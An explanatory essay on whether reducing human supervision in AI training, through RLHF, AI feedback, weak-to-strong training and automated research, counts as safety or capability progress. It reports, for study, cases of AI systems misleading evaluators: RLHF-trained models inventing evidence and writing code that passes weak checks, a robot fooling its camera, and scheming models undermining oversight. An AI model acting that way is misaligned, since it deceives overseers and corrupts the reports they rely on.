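# Is reducing reliance on human supervision safety progress or capability progress?

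## Where human supervision enters training, and why developers want less of it

Human supervision in AI training consists of the demonstrations, labels, ratings and checks that people use to tell a model what counts as good. Several lines of research try to reduce it. Some have one model grade another, some train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and some hand parts of the research itself to AI systems. Researchers often say the aim is safety, because models will increasingly do work that people cannot check and developers need another way to check it. The same methods also tend to make models more capable and cheaper to build, so people who agree about how a method works can still disagree about whether it is safety work.

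A large language model's training begins with almost no human supervision. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a system that continues documents. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a strong pretrained model is given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then runs on into scraps of web page about Florida's governor and internet gambling law. It already has the relevant knowledge, and in post-training people add some sense of which continuations people would want.

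### One round of RLHF

The best-known way to add human supervision to training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly with a second model, itself trained to predict human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that later work followed, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The feedback cycle came next, and a single prompt is enough to illustrate it.

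*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, takes its prompt from a public dataset of chatbot ratings. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is.

1. **Sample answers.** One answer reads "Jacob Zuma" and stops. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. (In the dataset these come from two different chatbots; in an ordinary round both come from the model in training.)
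2. **Collect a human comparison.** A rater reads both and prefers the Ramaphosa answer. InstructGPT's contractors, about 40 of them, ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. **Fit a reward model.** This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in their rewards: P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters actually made.
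4. **Train against it.** The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps it from exploiting quirks in the reward model.

The last step, reinforcement learning, involves no raters. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the rankings and another 31,000, with no human labels, for this step. RLHF is therefore already a way to limit how much human judgement training requires, and Ouyang and colleagues note that having people supervise every task a model performs would be prohibitively expensive.

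The reward model also has to infer why the rater preferred an answer. The Ramaphosa answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, and one comparison doesn't show which of these qualities led the rater to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that a similar confusion had affected their own model, which hedged on simple questions. They suspected the hedging arose partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

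RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. Lambert describes it alongside training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer, replaces the human rater. How much RLHF sped up AI progress overall is disputed.

### What a label costs, and what it is worth

Developers have a commercial reason to want fewer human labels, which are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a judgement by a frontier model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents for a human judgement and 6 cents for an AI one. Specialists cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) gives a figure of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist, on tasks that can take several hours each. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as about $500,000 over six weeks,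 and says work in mathematics or programming is booked weeks in advance. Laboratories pay anyway, and Lambert says they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

A shortage of labels is not in itself a safety problem, since a company can ship a worse product or ship it later. Safety researchers worry about labels that are wrong in ways more money will not fix. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) distinguishes these from the slips of raters who are tired, rushed or paid by the item, which better working conditions would reduce. People also judge difficult work badly when they have all the information and time they want. The paper cites *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), in which raters with no time limit missed more than half of the critical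 errors in model-written summaries. Because the reward tracks approval, training favours whatever raters approve of, including errors they fail to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that last effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. On programming, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the judges' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. In one of the question-answering set-ups, judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0%. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote less readable programs that still passed the judges' simple tests.

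The experiment has weaknesses. Judges had three minutes per question and ten per program, so paying for more time could have reduced some of their error. The programming reward was an automatic check of whether code passed the two easiest tests, meant to imitate how raters check code, rather than a model fitted to their ratings. The result is still worrying, because training against an approximation of human judgement made that judgement a less reliable guide than before.

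Newer studies compare people and models directly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 non-experts. Their majority answers were right 49.9% of the time on a mixed set of hard questions, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Panels of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet scored 65.3%. The scores are close partly because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which models had scored below 70%.

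People and models make different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, Shi and colleagues' panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a method that always chose the correct answer when either had it would reach 78.0% accuracy. Nobody has built such a method, and automatic rules for picking the better answer were slightly less accurate, on average, than always trusting the better single source. AI help also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Panels that saw the model's candidate answers were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, against 36.7% for unaided panels. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in fact-checking, where combining human and AI ratings beat either alone, and raters relied on the AI more sensibly when they saw its search results without its verdict.

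People still catch things that models miss, but an unaided non-expert is no longer an obviously better judge than a cheap model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between overseer and system widens. They do not intend to rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

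Using a model to grade answers can address both the cost of human labels and their unreliability. A model that grades answers for under a cent saves money, and it also improves the training signal if it catches errors that raters miss. But a model that only reproduces crowdworkers' ratings saves just as much money and keeps their blind spots. It may also add its own. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI-generated data is consistent and more biased. The savings are easy to measure, but the gain in accuracy is hard to confirm on the tasks where it matters, because nobody has the right answers to compare against.

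### Four things "less human supervision" can mean

The phrase covers at least four changes, and a developer can make any one of them without the rest.

The simplest way to reduce human supervision is to use fewer human labels. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write one poem with that rule in the prompt and one without it, then record the first as the preferred answer. No rater reads either poem, although any rater could. People still choose the rule and decide whether to release the model.

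A different change is to stop relying on human judgment alone for work that people cannot judge without help. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that people read while looking for flaws in summaries. This method needs as many human ratings as before, but the ratings no longer depend only on what raters would have noticed by themselves.

People can also have less say over what the goals should be. In RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues attribute that say to the contractors (who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time), the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts filled the dataset. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model critiques and compares answers against written principles, removes the need for many human labels, but people still write the principles. Lambert also describes a reward model that generates its own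 principles as it scores. People can lose their say over the standard even when they still provide every label. For example, a developer could let a model draft the rating instructions and then hire the usual number of contractors to apply them to answers they fully understand.

Finally, people can have less authority over what developers train or deploy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action an AI agent takes on a long task. It asks for human decisions at set points, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A laboratory could loosen its approval requirements for launching training runs without changing the human ratings or human-written instructions used in those runs.

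People can also lose authority over the work while still formally approving it. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition does not require the person to understand the work, and they call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems a little strong, since someone who does not follow the code can still halt a run, but their approval is very weak evidence that the code is sound.

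The safety argument does not apply equally to every kind of human supervision. Evidence that raters misjudge hard work is a reason to improve or replace their verdicts on that work. It does not justify letting a model choose the goals or dropping the human decision about release, because a person who cannot check a proof may still be the right one to decide what it is for.

### Strengthening the overseer, or relying on the student

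Scalable oversight is one of two broad strategies researchers use for work that is too hard for an unaided person to judge. It strengthens the overseer, usually with AI help. The term's meaning has shifted between the two motives for wanting less supervision. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight, which is mostly a matter of cost, and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

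In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The method doesn't improve the overseer, and relies on how the stronger model generalizes from flawed labels.

Suppose a rater misjudges one program in three. Under scalable oversight, developers might give the rater a model-written critique, or have two copies of the model argue over whether the program works, until the rater's verdicts are reliable enough for ordinary training. This fails if the help misleads the rater, or if the rater defers to it, as Shi and colleagues' assisted panels may have done. Under weak-to-strong training, developers keep the faulty verdicts. They bet that a strong model already has a good grasp of what working code is, and that training on the verdicts will get it to use that knowledge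 (elicitation) rather than learn what this particular rater approves. This fails if the model copies the rater's mistakes.

Ansh, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, calls scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization orthogonal but argues that researchers should treat them as one direction. Both try to train models well where people have trouble evaluating the results. Both can also be tested by hiding the correct answers from a protocol, running it, and then scoring its results. The two are easy to combine. For example, a rater could read a model's critiques of two answers, pick one and state a confidence level, and developers could then train the reward model only on the confident choices. *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) instead list weak-to-strong work as a kind of scalable oversight.

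The difference reappears if a model might be scheming, meaning that it works against its overseers while appearing to cooperate. Ansh proposes an adversarial test in which a red team supplies models built to undermine the protocol, and the protocol's designers have to show that it still works. The test may be unfair to many weak-to-strong methods, and Ansh doesn't yet see a clear way to become confident that those methods would work against a schemer.

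When a method lets developers train and check models with less human judgement, does it reduce the expected harm from AI more than it hastens dangerous capabilities? What evidence would let a laboratory or a funder tell?

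## What separates a safety gain from a capability gain

Weighing the harm a method prevents against the danger it hastens requires deciding which of its effects count as which. Researchers have proposed several tests for this, and they give different results even for something as modest as teaching a model to admit doubt. Most of the tests are based on an argument about the order in which technologies arrive.

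### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) doubted that governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. If a development helps attack and defence equally, Bostrom considered it neutral for security unless a responsible country makes it.

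In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and research funders. Their main example is climate change, where developing low-emission technology sooner limits the damage. They suggest advancing technologies that defend against a risky technology, make it safer or replace it. This only works if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

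Foresight looks like the weaker of the two. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen collects technologies that people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield seems defensive, but many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. The most awkward example comes from Bostrom's own paper, which lists superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger is getting attention.

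Safety gains are harder to separate from capability gains in machine learning because a safeguard is often a change to the same model that poses the hazard, whereas a vaccine doesn't make a virus more infectious. For example, a model that follows instructions better is easier to keep within limits and also better at whatever people ask of it.

Safety work and capability work also need different evidence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), capability researchers show what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, including in rare and hostile conditions. That is much harder to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason why automating AI research might speed up safety work less than capability work.

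### The externality test

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the idea to a single experiment, comparing an existing model, A, with two attempts to improve it. Model B scores higher than A on a safety measure and the same on general capability, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks. Model C scores higher on both. C's extra capability is a capabilities externality, a side effect of research aimed at safety. More capable models can be safer or more dangerous, so only B is a fairly clear improvement.

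Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to report a safety score and a capability score together, and to show that the balance between them has improved. More cautious researchers can use only methods that barely affect capability. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside urge safety researchers to follow this stricter rule, and say it is easy to follow in over a dozen lines of research.

Anomaly detection, noticing inputs or behaviour unlike anything in training, shows why the second score matters. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a team could train a better classifier, report the improved detection score and call it safety progress. Hendrycks and Woodside calculate that even a perfectly accurate classifier on this trend would reach only about 88% on a standard detection measure, where guessing scores 50%. Any further gain has to come from methods aimed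 at detection itself, and some of those already beat the trend without raising accuracy much.

Training on human preferences does badly on this test. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so a model trained to please them on summaries or code may simply become more capable. They also split up truthfulness, which many people regard as a safety goal. They count accuracy as capability, and calibration (stating the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true) as safety.

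A company will hesitate to sell a model that fails on unusual inputs or confidently states falsehoods. Research that fixes either problem therefore removes a commercial bottleneck, even if it doesn't raise scores on any capability benchmark. It may also remove a research bottleneck. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for automated research or deployment, so alignment difficulties may hold capabilities back.

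A defender of the test can reply that only general capability should count, and commercial value isn't general capability. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that safer systems are more likely to reach the market, but they expect this to hasten danger far less than direct work on capabilities does. They may be right about most individual papers. But ignoring revenue means the test misses one of the main ways that safety work speeds up AI, and counting it rules out most of the safety work that developers would adopt. The test is still a good way to catch a model C presented as a model B.

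### The ratio test

A more forgiving rule accepts some acceleration if the safety gain is large enough. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, argues that most practical alignment techniques both shorten the time until advanced AI and improve the odds that it goes well, so people shouldn't treat whether a technique is dual-use as a yes-or-no question. The post calls RLHF both an alignment technique and a capability technique. It argues that RLHF accelerates AI too much for the safety it adds, because it helps mostly with the kind of alignment that products need and much less with the kind that would restrain a superintelligence.

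The post also describes a selection effect inside AI companies, in which people join to work on alignment, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one whose ratio is just good enough to defend to their friends.

A ratio leaves out the size of a project's effects, as two hypothetical projects show. Project A is a small tool that catches one rare kind of deception. Project B is an oversight method that changes how every large laboratory trains its models. Suppose we could measure how many percentage points each project changes the chance of catastrophe, and how many days closer it brings dangerous capabilities.

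| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed (points) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Acceleration (days) | 1 | 200 |
| Risk removed per day of acceleration | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Net gain if each lost day adds 0.002 points of risk | 0.008 | 0.6 |
| Net gain if each lost day adds 0.006 points of risk | 0.004 | −0.2 |

Project A removes twice as much risk per lost day as Project B. B is still 75 times as valuable if each lost day adds 0.002 points of risk, but at 0.006 points B does harm while A still helps slightly. So the ratio can show whether a project is worth doing, once someone has estimated how much risk a lost day adds, but it can't rank projects of different sizes. To rank them, a funder has to take the risk each project removes and subtract the number of lost days times the risk each lost day adds. Estimates of that added risk are disputed.

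The ratio also doesn't show which risk has fallen. B's whole percentage point might come from refusing requests by criminals. In that case, B would not help a laboratory reduce the risk of models deceiving their overseers. Real projects are even harder to compare because no one can measure the chance of catastrophe directly. One team may report fewer harmful replies and another may report catching more sabotage attempts, but the two figures have no common unit.

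*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models how a poor ratio of safety to capability gains would affect a funder. In the model, an intermediary arranges for competing laboratories to share resources, charges them a fee for the acceleration this causes, and spends the fee on alignment research. A share ρ of that research advances capabilities. The rate at which the field learns about safety then grows in proportion to (1 − ρ) times the money spent, and capability growth rises in proportion to ρ times the money. The fund eventually makes the race safe if ρ is below a critical value, but if ρ is too high, a bigger fund won't make it safe.

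The warning for funders is sound, but ρ is hard to estimate. Kapelko takes it from the correlation between a piece of work and general benchmark performance, but that correlation is not the same as the share of a grant that speeds up AI.

### The position test

Both tests treat safety and acceleration as properties of the research. On a different view, they depend on the situation the research enters. Steiner, an alignment researcher, illustrates this with a toy game. Players unlock technologies on a branching tree, and each one comes faster if they already have the technologies that lead to it. The tree ends in two kinds of superintelligent AI, yellow ones that turn out well and red ones that don't. As soon as anyone unlocks either kind, the hastiest players start building it. Some players are curious, some want profit, some rush to the nearest superintelligence of either colour, and some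 want yellow to come first.

In this game, a technology is good if having it for free would improve the chance of reaching yellow first, given what is already unlocked and how the other players behave. The same technique can therefore be good one year and bad another. For example, robustness to unusual inputs might be one step in a careful alignment plan, but someone else can use it to extend a model to new fields without adopting the rest of the plan. Steiner suggests that researchers ask who else would want the technique and what uses it has outside alignment.

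Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that the safety of any technical advance depends on the people who will use it. An obedient model will help a user write code for a dangerous AI system. Tools for reading a model's internals help developers understand what they are building, which lets them build faster. A truthful model will also answer questions about how to make an unsafe one. Critch adds that faster progress can make people safer. If advanced AI came late, it might have a large stock of computing power available and improve abruptly.

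Bostrom himself moved toward this view. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the concept, quotes his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he says it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context.

The position test is the most realistic of the three and the hardest to apply. It yields few general rules. A funder with a hundred applications can't forecast every laboratory's behaviour for each one, and people with different forecasts will classify the same technology differently. A researcher who wants to do a project can usually imagine a future in which it helps. Nielsen recommends repeated, independent evaluations by people with different outlooks, which would at least make such wishful forecasts harder to sustain.

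### Scoring each risk separately

Another approach is to list a method's effects on each risk instead of drawing a single line between safety and capability. In scalable oversight, for example, a rater who catches more errors with AI help gives training a more accurate target, so the model is less likely to learn goals that conflict with what people want. The same accuracy also makes the model a better product. Wider use creates more opportunities for misuse, commercial success intensifies competition between laboratories, and models able to deceive their overseers may arrive sooner.

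A list like this is more informative than a label, but a funder still has to decide yes or no, which requires weighing the entries against each other. Two reviewers who agree on every entry can reach opposite decisions because one fears misuse more and the other fears loss of control more, but they will at least know that this is where they disagree.

### Four ways alignment work can do harm

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. It offers governments and foundations a starting list of four ways that improving alignment could increase large-scale risk.

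The relative progress problem is that alignment work may advance capabilities more than it advances safeguards. Alignment work can make models more useful, and more useful models earn money for the next training run and help with AI research. It can also produce ideas for better models. For example, work on reverse-engineering neural networks inspired a design for handling longer texts. Guest and colleagues expect such accidental insights to matter little, because many people are already looking for them on purpose. They also warn that researchers may describe capability projects as alignment to get funding.

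Alignment work can also create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators. A technique can also work well on present models but fail on later ones, after people have stopped worrying. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have helped the world by releasing its erratic Bing chatbot without better alignment training, since the episode drew attention to the problem and caused little harm.

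The dangerous valley problem arises because a developer doesn't bear all the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model gains the developer 10 and society as a whole 20, but in a catastrophe the developer would lose 50 and society 1,000. The developer expects to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, while society expects to gain only if it is below 2%. If an alignment technique cuts the chance from 30% to 10%, the developer will release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Society then has an expected loss of 80 (20 − 100), even though the model is three times safer.

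In the bad principal problem, the person or organisation that the system obeys wants to do harm, and better alignment makes the system more useful for doing it. Guest and colleagues distinguish this from misuse by ordinary customers, which better alignment with a well-meaning developer should reduce. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think approaches that avoid this are possible in principle.

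Comparing safety scores with capability scores would reveal only one of the four, relative progress. The other three depend on what people believe about a model, who bears the losses if it fails and who controls it. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very valuable, and that governance measures such as outside audits and licensing can contain these problems well enough.

### Dual use is not the same as misuse

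"Dual use" here means that a method can make models both safer and more capable. In arms control, it usually means that the same technology can serve good and bad purposes. The bad purposes are called misuse here.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in the ICML machine-learning conference paper *Position*, use the term in the arms-control sense. They argue that alignment researchers are building tools for censors. Developers can filter training data, train a model to refuse certain requests, or screen its answers before the user sees them, and each technique works equally well on bomb-making instructions and on criticism of a government. They reserve "misuse" for uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision, so that the word doesn't cover every contested decision about content.

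Their evidence includes reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also describe how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shifted towards his political views, apparently after changes to its system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

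These cases show that governments and owners use such methods for political control. They are weaker evidence that alignment research made this control much easier, since keyword lists and hidden instructions need little research. Ball and Hackemann also acknowledge that a censor can simply ban foreign models. They want alignment research to continue, and call for better audits, competition between models and more candour from researchers about misuse.

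They also point out that to bend RLHF towards an ideology, a developer has to select and brief sympathetic annotators, collect their ratings and retrain the reward model. With Constitutional AI, the developer can simply edit the principles. Removing human raters therefore also removes people who might have objected, or at least noticed. A capability benchmark wouldn't measure that loss. Similarly, a refusal filter may be useful to a censor even if it adds nothing to a model's capability.

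### A hard case: a model that reports its uncertainty accurately

A training method might make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after this training. Before, its stated confidence is 95% on every question. Afterwards, its stated confidence is 95% on 600 questions, of which it gets 570 right, and 32.5% on the other 400, of which it gets 130 right.

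The method easily passes the externality test, because accuracy is still 70% and calibration is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of safety goals. But it also makes the model much more useful to the developer. Before, the model was wrong 30% of the time with no warning, so it was useless unless a person checked every answer. Now the developer can send 400 answers to human reviewers and let the other 600 through with an error rate of 5%. The developer could also train the next model on those 600 answers without paying anyone to label them.

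The ratio depends on which safety gain you count. The method should prevent many ordinary accidents, because people will know when to distrust the model. It does much less about a model that is working against its overseers, since such a model could misstate its confidence. Someone who cares mainly about that danger would see a small safety gain and a real commercial boost.

The answer also depends on where a method is used and whether similar methods already exist. In a hospital that already uses the model, accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty mean that difficult cases go to a doctor. In a laboratory that is automating its own research, the same estimates let AI agents run for longer without supervision, because the agents stop only when they are unsure. If every laboratory already has a comparable method, publishing another one makes little difference in either setting.

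Accidents from overconfident answers fall, and competitive pressure probably rises a little. Misuse may rise too, because a criminal also benefits from knowing which instructions to double-check. The risk from a deceptive model stays about the same, or grows if people start to take stated confidence as a sign of honesty.

Position deserves the most weight here because the model's accuracy is fixed and the outcome depends on what the developer does with its reviewers. The method reduces harm if the reviewers concentrate on the 400 doubtful answers and keep sampling the confident ones. If the developer lays them off and stops checking the 600 confident answers, about 30 errors will go out undetected, and a safety case has to account for them.

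## What faster progress costs, and whether it would have come anyway

A method that brings dangerous AI some weeks closer leaves everyone working on safety with that much less time. How much this matters depends on what they would have achieved in those weeks, and on whether another developer would soon have sped up progress by the same amount. A project's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. RLHF is a good test case because safety researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on it, ChatGPT used it, and people on both sides of the debate have estimated how much time was lost.

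### Serial time

Researchers sometimes defend dual-use work by saying it helps safety more than capability. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, thinks most work defended this way does more harm than good. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he supposes that aligning an AGI (an AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 fall into four chunks of 25 years each, which can run side by side, but adding people can't shorten any of them.

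If AGI is 26 years away, the field has just enough time. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too little to finish any of the four chunks of serial work. This is true even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, which is nine-tenths of the total work alignment requires.

Losing two years matters in this example only because AGI arrives close to when the work would be finished. If AGI were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the four chunks would not be finished anyway. Since nobody knows the date, it makes more sense to treat lost time as a lower probability of finishing. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 50 years. Bringing it two years closer then lowers the chance of having the necessary 25 years from 50% to 46%. That is a serious loss, but a good enough project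 could make up for it elsewhere. Soares says his actual view is more complicated than this toy example, but he does expect serial time to be a key resource.

He expects this because of how mathematics and physics have developed. He thinks a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation has enough technical skill to see the problem in a new way, and that alignment may need to go through this several times. By contrast, thousands of people can work at the same time on observing how current models behave. He also expects only "a handful of years if we're lucky" between early AGI and the point where it is too late.

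Several replies to the post question whether the serial part is that long. One commenter suggests that a "craft" of alignment may be enough. Researchers would then need only methods that work on current systems, and those systems could help align slightly stronger ones. Another points out that engineering parallelises much better than theory, as wartime technology programmes showed. A defender of Soares answers that engineers can work in parallel once someone has figured out what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage.

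One commenter asks Soares about scalable oversight, noting that some alignment plans depend on it while it uses up time that other plans need. So even if safety researchers agree on how much a method speeds up AI, they can disagree about whether it is worth pursuing, because some have plans that need the method and others have plans that need more time.

Another commenter asks whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, a safety team that contributes only parallel capability work barely changes when AGI arrives. Soares's argument depends on capability research being easier to speed up than alignment theory. That is plausible if AGI mostly requires scaling existing methods, but the toy model doesn't show it.

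### Can AI labour shorten the serial part?

A machine could do 25 years' worth of human thinking in less than 25 calendar years. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much faster the work might go. Finnveden imagines a cautious group that leads its competitors, stops improving its models when they become too dangerous, and sets those models to work on alignment.

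He assumes that 100 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) produce as much alignment progress as one second of a researcher's time, and that the model writes them in ten parallel streams of ten. At 50 tokens a second, each stream takes a fifth of a second, so the model works five times as fast as a person. It also runs around the clock instead of eight hours a day, so it is fifteen times as fast overall. With enough hardware, each month of lead would then equal 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. His inputs actually imply about 40,000 researchers, but they are too rough for the difference to matter, and he says he more or less made up the 100-token figure. At fifteen times human speed, one of Soares's 25-year chunks would take 20 months.

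The general idea has some support. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop a widely used measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, describes it as the amount of serial human labour they can replace with a 50% success rate. He adds in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that when AI systems succeed, they are usually much faster than people.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only technological advances such as faster chips shorten each one. A million AI researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell writes that this limit has barely been studied. It applies to capability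 research as much as to safety research.

Institutions may be slower still. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, disputes the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that the bottleneck is structural barriers and missing institutional capacity rather than a shortage of intelligence. In his notes, the researcher David Africa gives the example of Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a judge. He writes that this work has moved slowly despite strong teams and access to automation, partly because the AI jurors made correlated mistakes.

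Finnveden warns that if alignment methods depend on people checking each step, research can go no faster than those people can check. This is a real argument for needing less human supervision, since it might fit years of safety research into months. But it would also remove the same limit on capability research.

AI labour therefore makes Soares's 25 years look less fixed, but time is still valuable. If a month late in development is worth 15 ordinary months of research, losing that month is far worse than losing one today. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, likewise gives priority to slowing down late, when haste is riskier and AI systems can help with alignment and governance.

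### The case that RLHF cost little

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on RLHF for part of the time between 2017 and 2020, still defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He saw it as a first step towards scalable oversight. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in what would go wrong once it worked. He considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to go straight to human ratings.

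Christiano's defence relies on several premises, some stronger than others. He is most confident that others would have built RLHF. As models improved, training them towards human preferences became more valuable, which made it more certain that someone would do it. Christiano thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway.

He also thinks safety researchers account for a small share of capability progress, because they are few, they aren't trying to speed it up, and they work in a crowded field where each extra person adds less. In his view, RLHF makes models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous, so it brings danger sooner mainly by attracting money. He compares avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new taxes.

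Slowing progress by avoiding RLHF can also create an overhang, a build-up of unused potential that can later produce a sudden jump. If nobody makes models useful, people underestimate them for longer, so investment arrives later and grows faster from a lower base, leaving less time to react. Christiano would rather see transformative AI arrive when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because a $1 billion run leaves more room for rapid scaling. He expects the overhang to cancel most of the benefit of the slowdown.

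The overhang argument works only if most useful safety work happens late, with systems that are close to dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons to believe this. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and stronger systems can do alignment research themselves. The paper presents these as arguments for racing but argues against racing overall. The premise seems right for some problems, such as studying a model that can really deceive its overseers, but it is much less convincing for the conceptual work that Soares has in mind.

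Finally, later methods depend on RLHF. Debate and similar proposals train a model on a reward learned from an expensive overseer, so somebody had to get that kind of training working first. It is also hard to interest people in the eventual failures of RLHF before anyone has built it.

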